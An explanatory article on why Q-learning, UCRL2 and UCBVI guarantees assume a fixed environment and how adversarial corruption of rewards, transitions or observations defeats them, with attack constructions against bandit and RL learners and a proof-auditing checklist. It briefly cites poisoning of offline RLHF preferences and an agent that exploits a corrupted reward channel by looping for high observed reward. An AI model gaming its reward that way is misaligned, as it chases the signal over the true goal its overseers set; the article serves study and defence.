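# Why guarantees for stationary Markov decision processes fail when an adversary alters rewards or transitions

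## What a guarantee for a fixed environment says

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to behave by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Those surroundings are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). Much of the theory consists of guarantees that a given algorithm will approach the best possible behaviour in an MDP, or will lose at most a stated amount of reward on the way there. The classical theorems assume that all the data come from one reward function and one transition function, which governs how states follow one another. Someone who can tamper with the rewards or transitions can break that assumption, and a person relying on such a theorem then needs its exact statement to work out which of its conclusions still hold.

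### The model

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the reward has mean $R(s,a)$. Both depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means.

In a toy example, a pump is either sound or worn, and at every step an operator either runs it or services it. Running a sound pump earns a reward of 1 but wears it out one time in five. Running a worn pump earns a reward of 0.4, and the pump stays worn until the operator services it, which earns nothing for that step.

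| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal value $Q^*$ ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Run | 1 | Sound (0.8) or worn (0.2) | 8.47 |
| Sound | Service | 0 | Sound | 7.63 |
| Worn | Run | 0.4 | Worn | 7.26 |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Sound | 7.63 |

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward it collects on average from state $s$ onward, and there are two common ways to keep that total finite. One is to multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

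$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps in the future is weighted by about a third. The other way is to add up the rewards without discounting over a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon, and then start again. Each run of $H$ steps is called an episode.

Most algorithms work with a table $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and following some policy afterwards. $Q^*$ is this table for the best policy. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ turns any table of guesses into a new one:

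$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The new entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. $Q^*$ is the only table that $\mathcal{T}$ leaves unchanged, and taking the action with the largest $Q^*$ entry in each state is optimal. For the pump, this means running it while it is sound and servicing it when it is worn (7.63 for servicing against 7.26 for running), even though servicing earns no immediate reward.

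### What "stationary" means

"Stationary" can describe an environment, a policy or a probability distribution, and it is easy to mistakenly apply an assumption about one to another.

A *stationary MDP*, or fixed environment, has the same transition and reward distributions throughout learning. In episodic problems the requirement is a little looser: the distributions may differ between steps of an episode, as long as each step's distributions stay the same from one episode to the next. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate transition function for every step, whereas *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) assumes a single one for all steps. The difference matters little because one can include the step number in the state. "Worn at step 3" and "worn at step 4" then become two different states, and the enlarged MDP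 is stationary in the strict sense, although with $H$ steps per episode there are up to $H$ times as many states to learn about. Including the episode number in the same way doesn't help when the distributions change between episodes, because the learner would meet each enlarged state in only one episode.

A *stationary policy* chooses its action from the current state alone. Even in a fixed environment, such a policy may not be optimal when the episode has a fixed length. Suppose the pump is worn. With one step left, the operator should run it for 0.4, because servicing it would earn nothing. With two steps left, the operator should service it and then run it, which earns 1, against 0.8 for running it twice. Because the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, let policies depend on the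 step. When there is no horizon, some stationary policy is optimal in a fixed MDP. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is no longer true once the rewards change over time, because a policy adapted to the sequence of rewards would generally earn more.

A *stationary distribution* is defined for an MDP and a policy together. A stationary policy in a fixed MDP produces a Markov chain, a random sequence of states with constant transition probabilities. The stationary distribution gives the share of time spent in each state, and once the chain's state follows this distribution, it continues to do so. Under the optimal policy, the pump is sound 5/6 of the time and worn 1/6 of the time.

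From here on, "stationary" without a noun means the environment.

### Convergence to the right values

Anyone who knows $P$ and $R$ can compute $Q^*$ by value iteration, which means starting from an arbitrary table and applying $\mathcal{T}$ again and again. With finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and $\gamma<1$, the operator is a contraction. For any two tables $Q$ and $Q'$,

$$d(\mathcal{T}Q,\mathcal{T}Q')\le\gamma\,d(Q,Q'),$$

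where $d$ is the largest gap between corresponding entries of the two. Put $Q^*$ in place of $Q'$ and it follows that the largest error in the table shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ with every sweep. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, state the guarantee in this form: exponentially fast convergence to a unique fixed point.

If the pump's table starts with zeros everywhere, the first sweep copies the immediate rewards into it, so running a worn pump (0.4) looks better than servicing it (0). The second sweep reverses the order, with 0.76 for running and 0.9 for servicing. The largest error is 8.47 at the start and at most $0.9^{50}\times 8.47$, or about 0.04, after fifty sweeps.

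Q-learning does without knowledge of $P$ and $R$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the learner changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the learner's current entries are 6 for running a sound pump and 5 for servicing a worn one, with lower entries for the other action in each state. The learner runs the sound pump, receives a reward of 1, and the pump wears out. The bracket is then $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, and the entry for running a sound pump moves from 6 to $0.9\times6+0.1\times5.5=5.95$. If the pump had stayed sound, the bracket would have been $1+0.9\times6=6.4$ and the new entry 6.04.

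The average of 6.4 and 5.5, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.8\times6.4+0.2\times5.5=6.22$, which is also what the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ gives when applied to the same table. This is why *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as a stochastic form of value iteration. Each update is correct on average if the data are uncorrupted, but corruption can bias it.

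Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under a short list of conditions. Rewards are bounded, the learner stores a separate number for every state-action pair, and the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy, for every pair,

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i(s,a)=\infty,\qquad\sum_{i}\alpha_i(s,a)^2<\infty,$$

where $i$ counts the visits to that pair. The infinite sum lets an estimate travel as far as it must from a bad starting guess, and it also forces the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. The finite sum makes the random jitter die out. Step sizes of $1/(i+1)$ satisfy both. The constant 0.1 of the worked example fails the condition on squares, so an entry whose samples are random would keep fluctuating around its target.

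Later proofs relaxed these conditions. Jaakkola and colleagues, who minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, require the costs to have bounded variance instead of being bounded. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, also allows the choice of what to try next to depend on past experience. Almost every real learner explores this way, but Tsitsiklis observes that the 1992 proof implicitly excluded it.

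None of these theorems includes a fixed environment among its numbered conditions. Watkins and Dayan assume it in their description of the task, where the mean reward and the distribution of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reader who checks only the step sizes and the exploration will therefore miss the assumption that an adversary violates. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no number of steps after which the table is accurate. Tsitsiklis named the rate of convergence as a direction for further research. More recent analyses provide a rate, and Maity and Mitra cite an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations for clean data, up to logarithmic factors.

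### Regret and what the learner gets to see

A learner can converge in the end and still waste a great deal of reward before it does. Regret measures the waste. In an episodic problem with a fixed MDP, let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the learner follows in episode $k$ and $s_k$ the state in which the episode starts. After $K$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_1^{*}(s_k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right),$$

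where the subscript 1 means that the value counts from the first step of the episode. A learner stuck on a bad policy loses a similar amount every time, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero, and the algorithm is a no-regret learner.

The standard way to get such a guarantee is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the learner acts as though the environment were as rewarding as its data still allow. If that assumption is right, the learner does well, and if it is too optimistic, acting on it produces the data that correct it.

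UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, applies this idea to a single unbroken run of $T$ steps without discounting. It keeps the set of MDPs that are statistically plausible given the observations so far, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Regret here is $T$ times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward collected. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it is with high probability of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. The pump has diameter 5, since a sound pump takes five steps on average to wear out and a worn one takes one step to service. The theorem needs $D$ to be finite because exploration can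 land the learner in a bad region, and $D$ limits the expected time needed to get back out. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every MDP.

For episodic problems the corresponding algorithm is UCBVI, from Azar and colleagues. It estimates transition probabilities from counts pooled over all earlier episodes, runs value iteration backwards from the last step, and adds to each state-action value a bonus that shrinks as visits to that pair accumulate. Its better variant has regret of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, with $T=KH$, which matches the known lower bound provided that $T\ge H^3S^3A$ and $SA\ge H$. The theorem assumes that the reward function is known and deterministic, so strictly it does not cover a false reward signal. Azar and colleagues remark, however, that unknown random rewards pose no real difficulty.

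Even without an adversary, these $\sqrt{T}$ bounds mostly describe how regret grows, and they can be very loose about its size. Drago and colleagues re-derived the UCBVI bounds with smaller constants, but one remaining term is $616e\,H^2S^2AL^2$, where $L$ is a logarithm. They tested the algorithm on random MDPs with three states, three actions and horizons of 5 and 10. At horizon 10 and a million episodes, that term alone exceeds two billion, while the maximum possible regret is ten million. UCBVI did well in those tests, with regret far below its bound. A newer algorithm, MVP, achieves the optimal order for every $T$, but it began to show sublinear regret only at a million episodes.

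If the environment can change between episodes, the definition of regret itself needs attention, because there is no longer one optimal value $V^*$ to compare with. The usual replacement is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Writing $V_{1,k}$ for values in the environment of episode $k$, the regret becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_{1,k}^{\pi}(s_k)-V_{1,k}^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right).$$

In a fixed environment the two definitions agree. In a changing one the new benchmark can be modest. If action L pays 1 in odd episodes, action R pays 1 in even ones, and the wrong choice pays nothing, the best fixed policy earns half of the available reward. For an MDP that passes through $\ell$ constant periods, Jaksch and colleagues used a more demanding benchmark, the best policy of each period. Their restarted version of UCRL2 then has a regret bound of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A}$. This is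 no longer of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the bound becomes vacuous as the number of periods approaches the number of steps.

Feedback also limits what a learner can achieve. Under *bandit feedback*, it sees only the rewards and next states of the actions it took. An operator who ran the worn pump, for example, doesn't learn what servicing it would have done. Under *full-information feedback*, the learner sees the rewards for all states and actions after each episode, and in some settings the transitions as well. UCRL2 and UCBVI learn the transitions from bandit feedback. Maity and Mitra's version of Q-learning gets feedback between these two kinds, with one fresh random sample for every state-action pair at every iteration. In a fixed environment, bandit feedback mainly slows learning, because an action the learner skipped today will behave the same way tomorrow. If the environment changes from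 one episode to the next, the learner may never get another chance to observe what it missed.

### What an adversary does to a theorem

These theorems remain true when an adversary appears, because each is a conditional statement, but tampering can affect them in two different ways. The *base MDP* is the environment as it would be without interference, and the *corrupted MDP* is the environment that the learner's data actually come from.

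Suppose someone rigs the pump's meter so that running a worn pump always shows a reward of 0.9 when the true reward is 0.4. The readings still come from one reward function and one transition function, and every condition of the Q-learning theorem can hold. The table converges to a value of 9 for running a worn pump and 8.42 for servicing it, so the learner never services the pump again. In the base MDP that policy is worth 4 from the worn state, where the optimal policy is worth 7.63. UCRL2 would likewise have vanishing average regret on the meter's readings, while the pump's owner lost about 0.43 of real reward per step for as long as the pump ran. Maity and Mitra use this reasoning in a proof about an adversary that replaces rewards with a fixed probability, drawing the replacements from fixed distributions. They apply the ordinary convergence theorem to the MDP with the altered mean rewards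 and conclude that Q-learning converges to the fixed point of the wrong Bellman operator.

Now suppose the person at the meter can read the learner's table, and shows 0.9 for running a worn pump whenever servicing has the higher entry and 0 whenever running does. No function $R(s,a)$ generates these readings, so there is no $Q^*$ for the table to converge to and no $V^*$ with which to define regret. The theorems don't apply, and the learner might or might not stabilize. If the meter is rigged but constant, a user needs to know how far the optimum of the corrupted MDP lies from that of the base MDP. If the meter reacts to the learner, someone has to choose a benchmark to define regret, and then find out whether any algorithm can meet it.

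## How to find the proof steps that need a fixed environment

Most lines of a reinforcement learning proof concern a single moment, such as one sample or one update of the value table, and usually hold whatever an adversary does later. The proof needs a fixed environment where it connects different moments, for example by applying the same operator twice or averaging samples from different episodes. Someone who finds that line can often work out how much tampering the result survives. Value iteration, Q-learning and optimistic exploration connect moments in different ways, so the same adversary can do little harm to one and ruin another.

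### Contraction

The convergence proof for value iteration repeats one line. With $Q_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}Q_t$,

$$d(Q_{t+1},Q^*)=d(\mathcal{T}Q_t,\mathcal{T}Q^*)\le\gamma\,d(Q_t,Q^*).$$

The inequality is the contraction property. The equality relies on $\mathcal{T}Q^*=Q^*$, and this is the step that needs a fixed environment, because the next sweep has to leave the same $Q^*$ unchanged.

Now suppose sweep $t$ applies an operator $\mathcal{T}_t$ defined by rewards $R_t$ and transition probabilities $P_t$. Each $\mathcal{T}_t$ still shrinks the gap between any two tables by the factor $\gamma$, because the rewards cancel when the same operator is applied to both tables and the transition probabilities only average the remaining differences. But each operator has its own fixed point $Q^*_t$, so successive sweeps move the table towards different targets. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning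 in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) analyses learning under such a sequence of operators.

Suppose the fixed point moves by at most $D$ from one sweep to the next, and let $e_t=d(Q_t,Q^*_t)$ be the distance from the table to the current target. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le d(\mathcal{T}_tQ_t,Q^*_t)+d(Q^*_t,Q^*_{t+1})\le\gamma e_t+D.$$

Repeating this gives $e_t\le\gamma^t e_0+D(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$. The starting error dies out, and what remains is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$.

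For example, suppose a process has a single state, a single action that leads back to it, $\gamma=0.9$, and rewards that alternate between 1 and 0. The Bellman operators for the two rewards map an estimate $v$ to $1+0.9v$ and $0.9v$, with fixed points 10 and 0. Alternating them makes the estimate converge to a cycle between $1/0.19\approx5.26$ and $0.9/0.19\approx4.74$, so it approaches neither fixed point. The estimate also lags the true value by one step. Just after a reward of 1, it is 5.26, but the next reward is 0 and the discounted sum of future rewards is 4.74.

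Here $D=10$, so the tracking bound is 100, while the actual error is 5.26 at every step. Every possible value lies between 0 and 10, so a bound of 100 rules nothing out. With these rewards and this discount factor, the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 1.

The bound can be exact for slow, steady drift. If the reward in the same loop rises by 0.001 per step, the fixed point rises by 0.01 per step, and the estimate eventually trails it by 0.1, which equals $D/(1-\gamma)$. Csáji and Monostori also give an example with jumps, using two contractions of the number line with factor 0.9 and fixed points 1 and −1. Starting at 0 and alternating between them gives 1.9, −3.61 and 5.15, and the swings grow towards ±19. Bellman operators can't overshoot like this, because raising the entries of a table never lowers the result. If the rewards stay between 0 and 1 and the table starts between 0 and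 $1/(1-\gamma)$, it stays in that range no matter how the adversary orders the operators.

How large $D$ is depends on what the adversary changes. Csáji and Monostori show that altering the rewards by at most $\delta$ moves the fixed point by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For transitions their bound is

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|P_1(s'\mid s,a)-P_2(s'\mid s,a)\right|,$$

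where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards up to 1, the factors are 10 for rewards and 90 for transitions. The transition bound has to cover the worst MDP, and a particular one may be far less sensitive. Raising the pump's chance of wearing out from 0.20 to 0.21 gives a bound of 1.8, but the optimal values move by only about 0.06.

A wrong table can still produce an optimal policy. The values of the two actions differ by about 0.36 when the pump is worn and by 0.85 when it is sound, so a learner whose entries are all within 0.18 of the truth still acts optimally.

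### Stochastic approximation

Q-learning follows the Bellman operator through noisy samples. Its update has the form

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+\alpha_t\left[(\mathcal{T}Q_t)(s,a)-Q_t(s,a)+w_t(s,a)\right],$$

where $w_t$ is the difference between the sampled target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')$, and its mean. The general name for searching for a fixed point with noisy evaluations is stochastic approximation. For the noise to cancel out in the long run, Tsitsiklis requires

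$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t(s,a)\mid\mathcal{F}_t\right]=0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the history up to the moment just before the sample arrives.

The proof uses the fixed environment to justify the condition. *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) states explicitly that, given the past, the reward and next state for the state-action pair in question follow the fixed distributions of the MDP. The argument that the noise cancels depends on this statement.

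Zero mean is a weaker demand than identical samples. An adversary who adds +0.5 or −0.5 to every reward, by a fair coin flip, slows learning but leaves the limit where it was. To move the limit, they have to shift the conditional mean. If they change the mean reward to $R_t$ and the transitions to $P_t$, the sampled target acquires a bias

$$b_t(s,a)=R_t(s,a)-R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P_t(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right]\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a').$$

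The reward part depends only on the tampering. The transition part also depends on the learner's table, because swapping one next state for another biases the target only if their best entries differ. Suppose the best entry is 6 for a sound pump and 5 for a worn one. Raising the chance of wear from 0.2 to 0.3 then biases the target for running a sound pump by $0.9\times0.1\times(5-6)=-0.09$.

Whether the learner forgets a bias depends on how the step sizes average it. In Tsitsiklis's proof, the noise matters only through a running average $W_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)W_t+\alpha_tw_t$, which must tend to zero, and one can put the bias through the same formula. After update $t$, a bias from update $k$ has the weight

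$$\alpha_k\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j).$$

The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the product tends to zero and any single bounded bias fades. With step size $1/(i+1)$ at the $i$-th visit, the running average is the sum of the biases so far divided by $i+1$. This gives the following cases.

| Bias in the sampled targets | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|
| Bounded, in finitely many updates | None |
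| In every update, but tending to 0 | None |
| Bounded, in a share of updates that tends to 0, with step size $1/(i+1)$ | None |
| The same nonzero amount in every update | Moves the limit |
| The same nonzero amount in a fixed share of updates, at random | Moves the limit |

Even without an adversary, proofs can rely on a bias vanishing. Jaakkola and colleagues used this approach for TD(λ), an algorithm that estimates the value of a fixed policy. They showed that the difference between updating the estimates during a sequence of states and updating them at its end vanishes. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) likewise analyses a contractive iteration whose noise includes a bias and a part that averages to zero.

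A small persistent bias causes limited error. If no bias exceeds $B$, each target is off by at most $\gamma$ times the current error plus $B$. The long-run error $L$ therefore satisfies $L\le\gamma L+B$, so $L\le B/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.9$, rewards that are permanently off by up to 0.01 cause a long-run error of at most 0.1 in the table. Csáji and Monostori's theorem for changing environments gives the bound $4\rho/(1-\gamma)$, where $\rho$ is the greatest long-run distance between the changing fixed points and $Q^*$. In this example $\rho$ can be 0.1, which gives a much weaker bound of 4, but the theorem also covers operators that have little in common except nearby fixed points. The theorem's conditions restrict changes only in the limit, so finitely many large changes do not affect the result, unlike the permanent share of false rewards in Maity and Mitra's proof.

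"Harmless to the limit" can still mean very harmful for as long as anyone runs the algorithm. Return to the one-state loop and suppose that its true reward is always 0. An adversary shows a reward of 1 in the first 1,000 updates and then stops. With a starting estimate of 0 and step size $1/(i+1)$, the estimate climbs to 4.79. Each honest update then multiplies it by

$$1-\frac{1-\gamma}{i+1},$$

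because the target contains 0.9 times the estimate itself. The estimate therefore falls only about as fast as $i^{-0.1}$. After a million updates it is still 2.40, although only one reading in a thousand was false, and halving it again would take about a thousand times as many updates. The convergence theorem is correct about this learner, since the estimate does tend to zero.

The step size is part of the problem. With steps of $1/(i+1)^{0.6}$, which satisfy the same two conditions, the learner eliminates 99% of the error by about update 7,000. But these steps also give recent samples more weight, which makes a later attack more effective.

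The effect of a false sample also can't fade without new data on the corrupted entry. The endless exploration that the Q-learning theorem requires would provide that data, but algorithms with good regret bounds are designed to avoid actions that look bad, so their proofs can't assume that the effect will fade with time alone.

### Concentration

UCRL2 and UCBVI pool the samples for each state-action pair and allow for the error that chance could cause. The simplest version of this step is Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent samples lie between 0 and 1 and share the mean $\mu$, the probability that their average exceeds $\mu$ by more than

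$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

is at most $\delta$, and the same holds for falling short. The words "share the mean" contain the fixed environment.

If an adversary replaces $m$ of the $n$ samples with other numbers between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most $m/n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, the width from Hoeffding's inequality is about 0.0186, so with up to about 186 false samples the total error is still at most twice the width. This typically increases a regret bound by only a constant factor. However, the confidence interval no longer holds with the stated probability. For example, if the samples are fair coin flips and the adversary turns 186 zeros into ones, the true mean lies outside the interval about half the time. Widening the interval by $m/n$ restores the stated probability, provided the learner has a bound on $m$.

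The number of false samples whose error the width can cover grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, from about 19 out of 100 to 186 out of 10,000 and 1,860 out of a million. The tolerable share therefore falls from 19% to less than 0.2%. If an adversary falsifies 1% of the samples, the resulting error stays within the width at first but exceeds it after about 34,500 samples.

False transitions usually do more damage than false rewards. Replacing one of $n$ next states changes the estimated average next-state value by up to $1/n$ times the range of values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, that range can be 10. After discounting, one false next state can therefore shift a target as much as nine false rewards.

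It also matters whether the adversary knows which action the learner is about to take. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, consider a learner that picks its action at random after the adversary has fixed the false rewards. With high probability, the error in an action's average is at most a sampling width plus $2C/N$, where $C$ is the largest total change to any one action's rewards over a block of rounds and $N$ is the number of rounds in the block. Suppose the learner takes an action in about 100 of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary can change that action's rewards by 50 in total. An adversary that knew when the learner would take the action could shift the action's average by 0.5. If the adversary doesn't know, most of its changes fall in rounds when the learner takes a different action, and the corruption term is only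 0.01.

### Optimism

The calculation with $m/n$ treats $n$ as given. An optimistic learner uses its data to decide how often to sample each action, so an adversary who falsifies the data can also control $n$.

The multi-armed bandit is the clearest case. It has a single state, and each action, or "arm", has a fixed mean reward. The algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound) plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Its regret proof depends on one step, which shows that the upper end of the best arm's interval never falls below that arm's true mean $\mu^*$. Any arm UCB plays must then have an upper end of at least $\mu^*$, so each play loses at most twice the width of that arm's interval, and the width shrinks each time UCB plays the arm.

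Early corruption invalidates that line, because $m/n$ is large when $n$ is small. If an estimate is too high, the learner plays the arm and gets the data that correct it. But if the estimate for the best arm is too low, the learner stops playing it, so the false samples remain a large fraction of the few it has from that arm.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes how an adversary can make active arm elimination discard the best arm by corrupting only the first $O(\log T)$ of $T$ rounds. Active arm elimination is a relative of UCB that plays the remaining arms in turn and discards any arm whose confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The learner never plays a discarded arm again, so losing the best arm makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

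Their width without corruption is $\sqrt{\ln(2KT/\delta)/n}$ for $K$ arms. Take two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 and otherwise pay nothing, with $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$. The adversary shows 0 whenever the learner plays the better arm and 1 whenever it plays the worse one. The averages then differ by 1, and the intervals separate as soon as

$$2\sqrt{\frac{22.1}{n}}<1,$$

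which happens at $n=89$. After 178 rounds, less than 0.02% of the run, the adversary can leave. The learner plays the worse arm for the rest of the million rounds and loses about 200,000 in expected reward. If it had gone on to sample the better arm 10,000 times, the 89 false readings would have shifted that arm's average by less than 0.01.

UCB never permanently discards an arm, so the adversary has to repeat the attack occasionally. If the better arm's observed reward is always 0 and the worse arm's mean is 0.4, UCB with the common bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ tries the better arm only while its bonus exceeds roughly 0.4. This happens about $12.5\ln t$ times, or around 170 times in a million rounds. In a simulation in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), a large early attack followed by small additional ones made UCB play the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared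 with 156 rounds without the attack.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the rewards in total to manipulate UCB, and an attack that matches this bound up to factors of $\log\log T$. It also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average reward but sometimes picks one at random. The evidence for that comparison is weak. In the 2018 simulations, an attack made ε-greedy play the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

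Any learner whose regret on clean data grows only logarithmically has this weakness, because it must rarely play an arm that looks worse. Lykouris and colleagues point out in their lower-bound argument that there must then be a long stretch in which the learner plays such an arm only a constant number of times. An adversary who corrupts the rounds before that stretch can make the best arm look worse throughout it.

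In an MDP, a bad estimate for one action can also keep a learner from exploring the states that action leads to. For example, if false transitions make a door appear to lead back to the same room, an optimistic learner may stop opening it and then gather no data about any state behind it. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, warn that corruption in the initial episodes can irreversibly damage standard algorithms, which depend on those episodes for exploration.

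### A checklist for auditing a proof

1. Find the sentence that gives the distribution of each reward and next state, given the past. It may be in the description of the problem instead of the theorem. Check whether the adversary can make it false.
2. Put a time index on every $R$, $P$, $\mathcal{T}$, $Q^*$ and $V^*$, and see which equalities fail. Do the same for occupancy measures, the probabilities with which a policy visits each state-action pair, since they depend on the transition function.
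3. Where the proof uses a contraction, bound how far the fixed point can move per step and compare $D/(1-\gamma)$ with the range of possible values.
4. Where noise has to average out, add a bias $b_t$ and put it through the algorithm's own step sizes. If the bias fades, work out how many updates that takes.
5. Where the proof pools $n$ samples, add the shift that $m$ false ones can cause and compare it with the confidence width. Use the smallest $n$ at which the learner acts on the estimate.
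6. Check whether the learner keeps sampling actions that look bad. If it doesn't, a false sample can outlast the attack.

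## How to specify what the adversary can change

Checking a proof requires an exact description of the adversary. "Robust to 1% corruption" leaves open what the adversary corrupts, what it knows when it acts, how to count the 1%, and how much reward the learner should still earn. An algorithm with a good guarantee under one set of these specifications can have none under another.

### What the adversary alters

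An adversary may alter the world itself. If someone fits a poor bearing to the pump, running it really does wear it out more often. Or the adversary may leave the pump alone and falsify the records. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, study an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner and replaces the reward and next state in each record. The real transition function $P$ stays the same. In their scheme, the attacker replaces the true next state, with probability $\delta$, by a random draw from the $n$ states that could have followed. The learner's data then look as though they came from

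$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\delta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta}{n}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, a running pump that wears out one time in five appears to wear out 35% of the time. A learner that treats each record separately can't distinguish this from a poor bearing. One that keeps the records in order might notice that the pump was worn at the end of one record and sound at the start of the next.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) models the true reward and the observed reward separately and links them with a corruption function. In its boat-racing example, the two rewards agree on most routes, but even without an attacker, the agent finds a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0.

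The adversary can also interfere with what the agent sees before it acts. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) models an adversary that knows the true state $s$ and shows the agent any state from an allowed set $B(s)$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state, so even an agent that knows $P$ and $R$ exactly can make mistakes. Memory then becomes useful. For example, an operator who has just serviced the pump knows that a reading of "worn" must be false.

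*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) adds actions to the possible targets. In a recommender system, an attacker could fake a click (the reward), change a user's recorded age (the state) or slip an item into the recommendations (the action). If a system learns from a fixed set of recorded human preferences, an attacker can also target those preferences, as in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

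Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a simulator for others to train on. The simulator receives actions and returns states, and its users compute the rewards themselves, so the developer can alter transitions but cannot see or change rewards. The trained policy may be optimal for the simulated MDP but do badly in the real environment, so the damage appears only when the user deploys it. A learner that plans with a model estimated from corrupted data faces the same problem.

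Which rewards regret should use depends on whether the change is real. With the rigged meter, regret should use the base rewards. But if a customer really has started to pay 0.9 for the output of a worn pump, the learner is right to keep running it, and regret should use the changed rewards. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) makes the same point about learning from expert advice. Regret should use the losses after corruption if the adversary corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, and the original losses if it corrupts only what the learner observes.

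### What the adversary knows and when it acts

In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023), the adversary knows the learner's algorithm but must fix the transitions and losses of every episode before the first one starts. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021), it can adapt each episode's corruption to everything that happened in earlier ones. Lykouris and colleagues, in their work on episodic learning, also let it see the randomised policy that the learner is about to use, but not the outcome of the random choices. The strongest adversary in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) can choose its corruption after seeing each state and action.

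If the adversary sees each action before setting the rewards, learning can be hopeless. Suppose a learner chooses between L and R for $T$ rounds. After each choice, the adversary sets the reward of the chosen action to 0 and that of the other action to 1, so the learner earns nothing. The learner passes over one of the two actions in at least half of the rounds, so the recorded rewards of the best fixed action total at least $T/2$, and every algorithm has regret of at least $T/2$. If the adversary knows only the probability that the learner will choose each action, randomising helps, and Ito cites a best achievable regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$ for $N$ actions.

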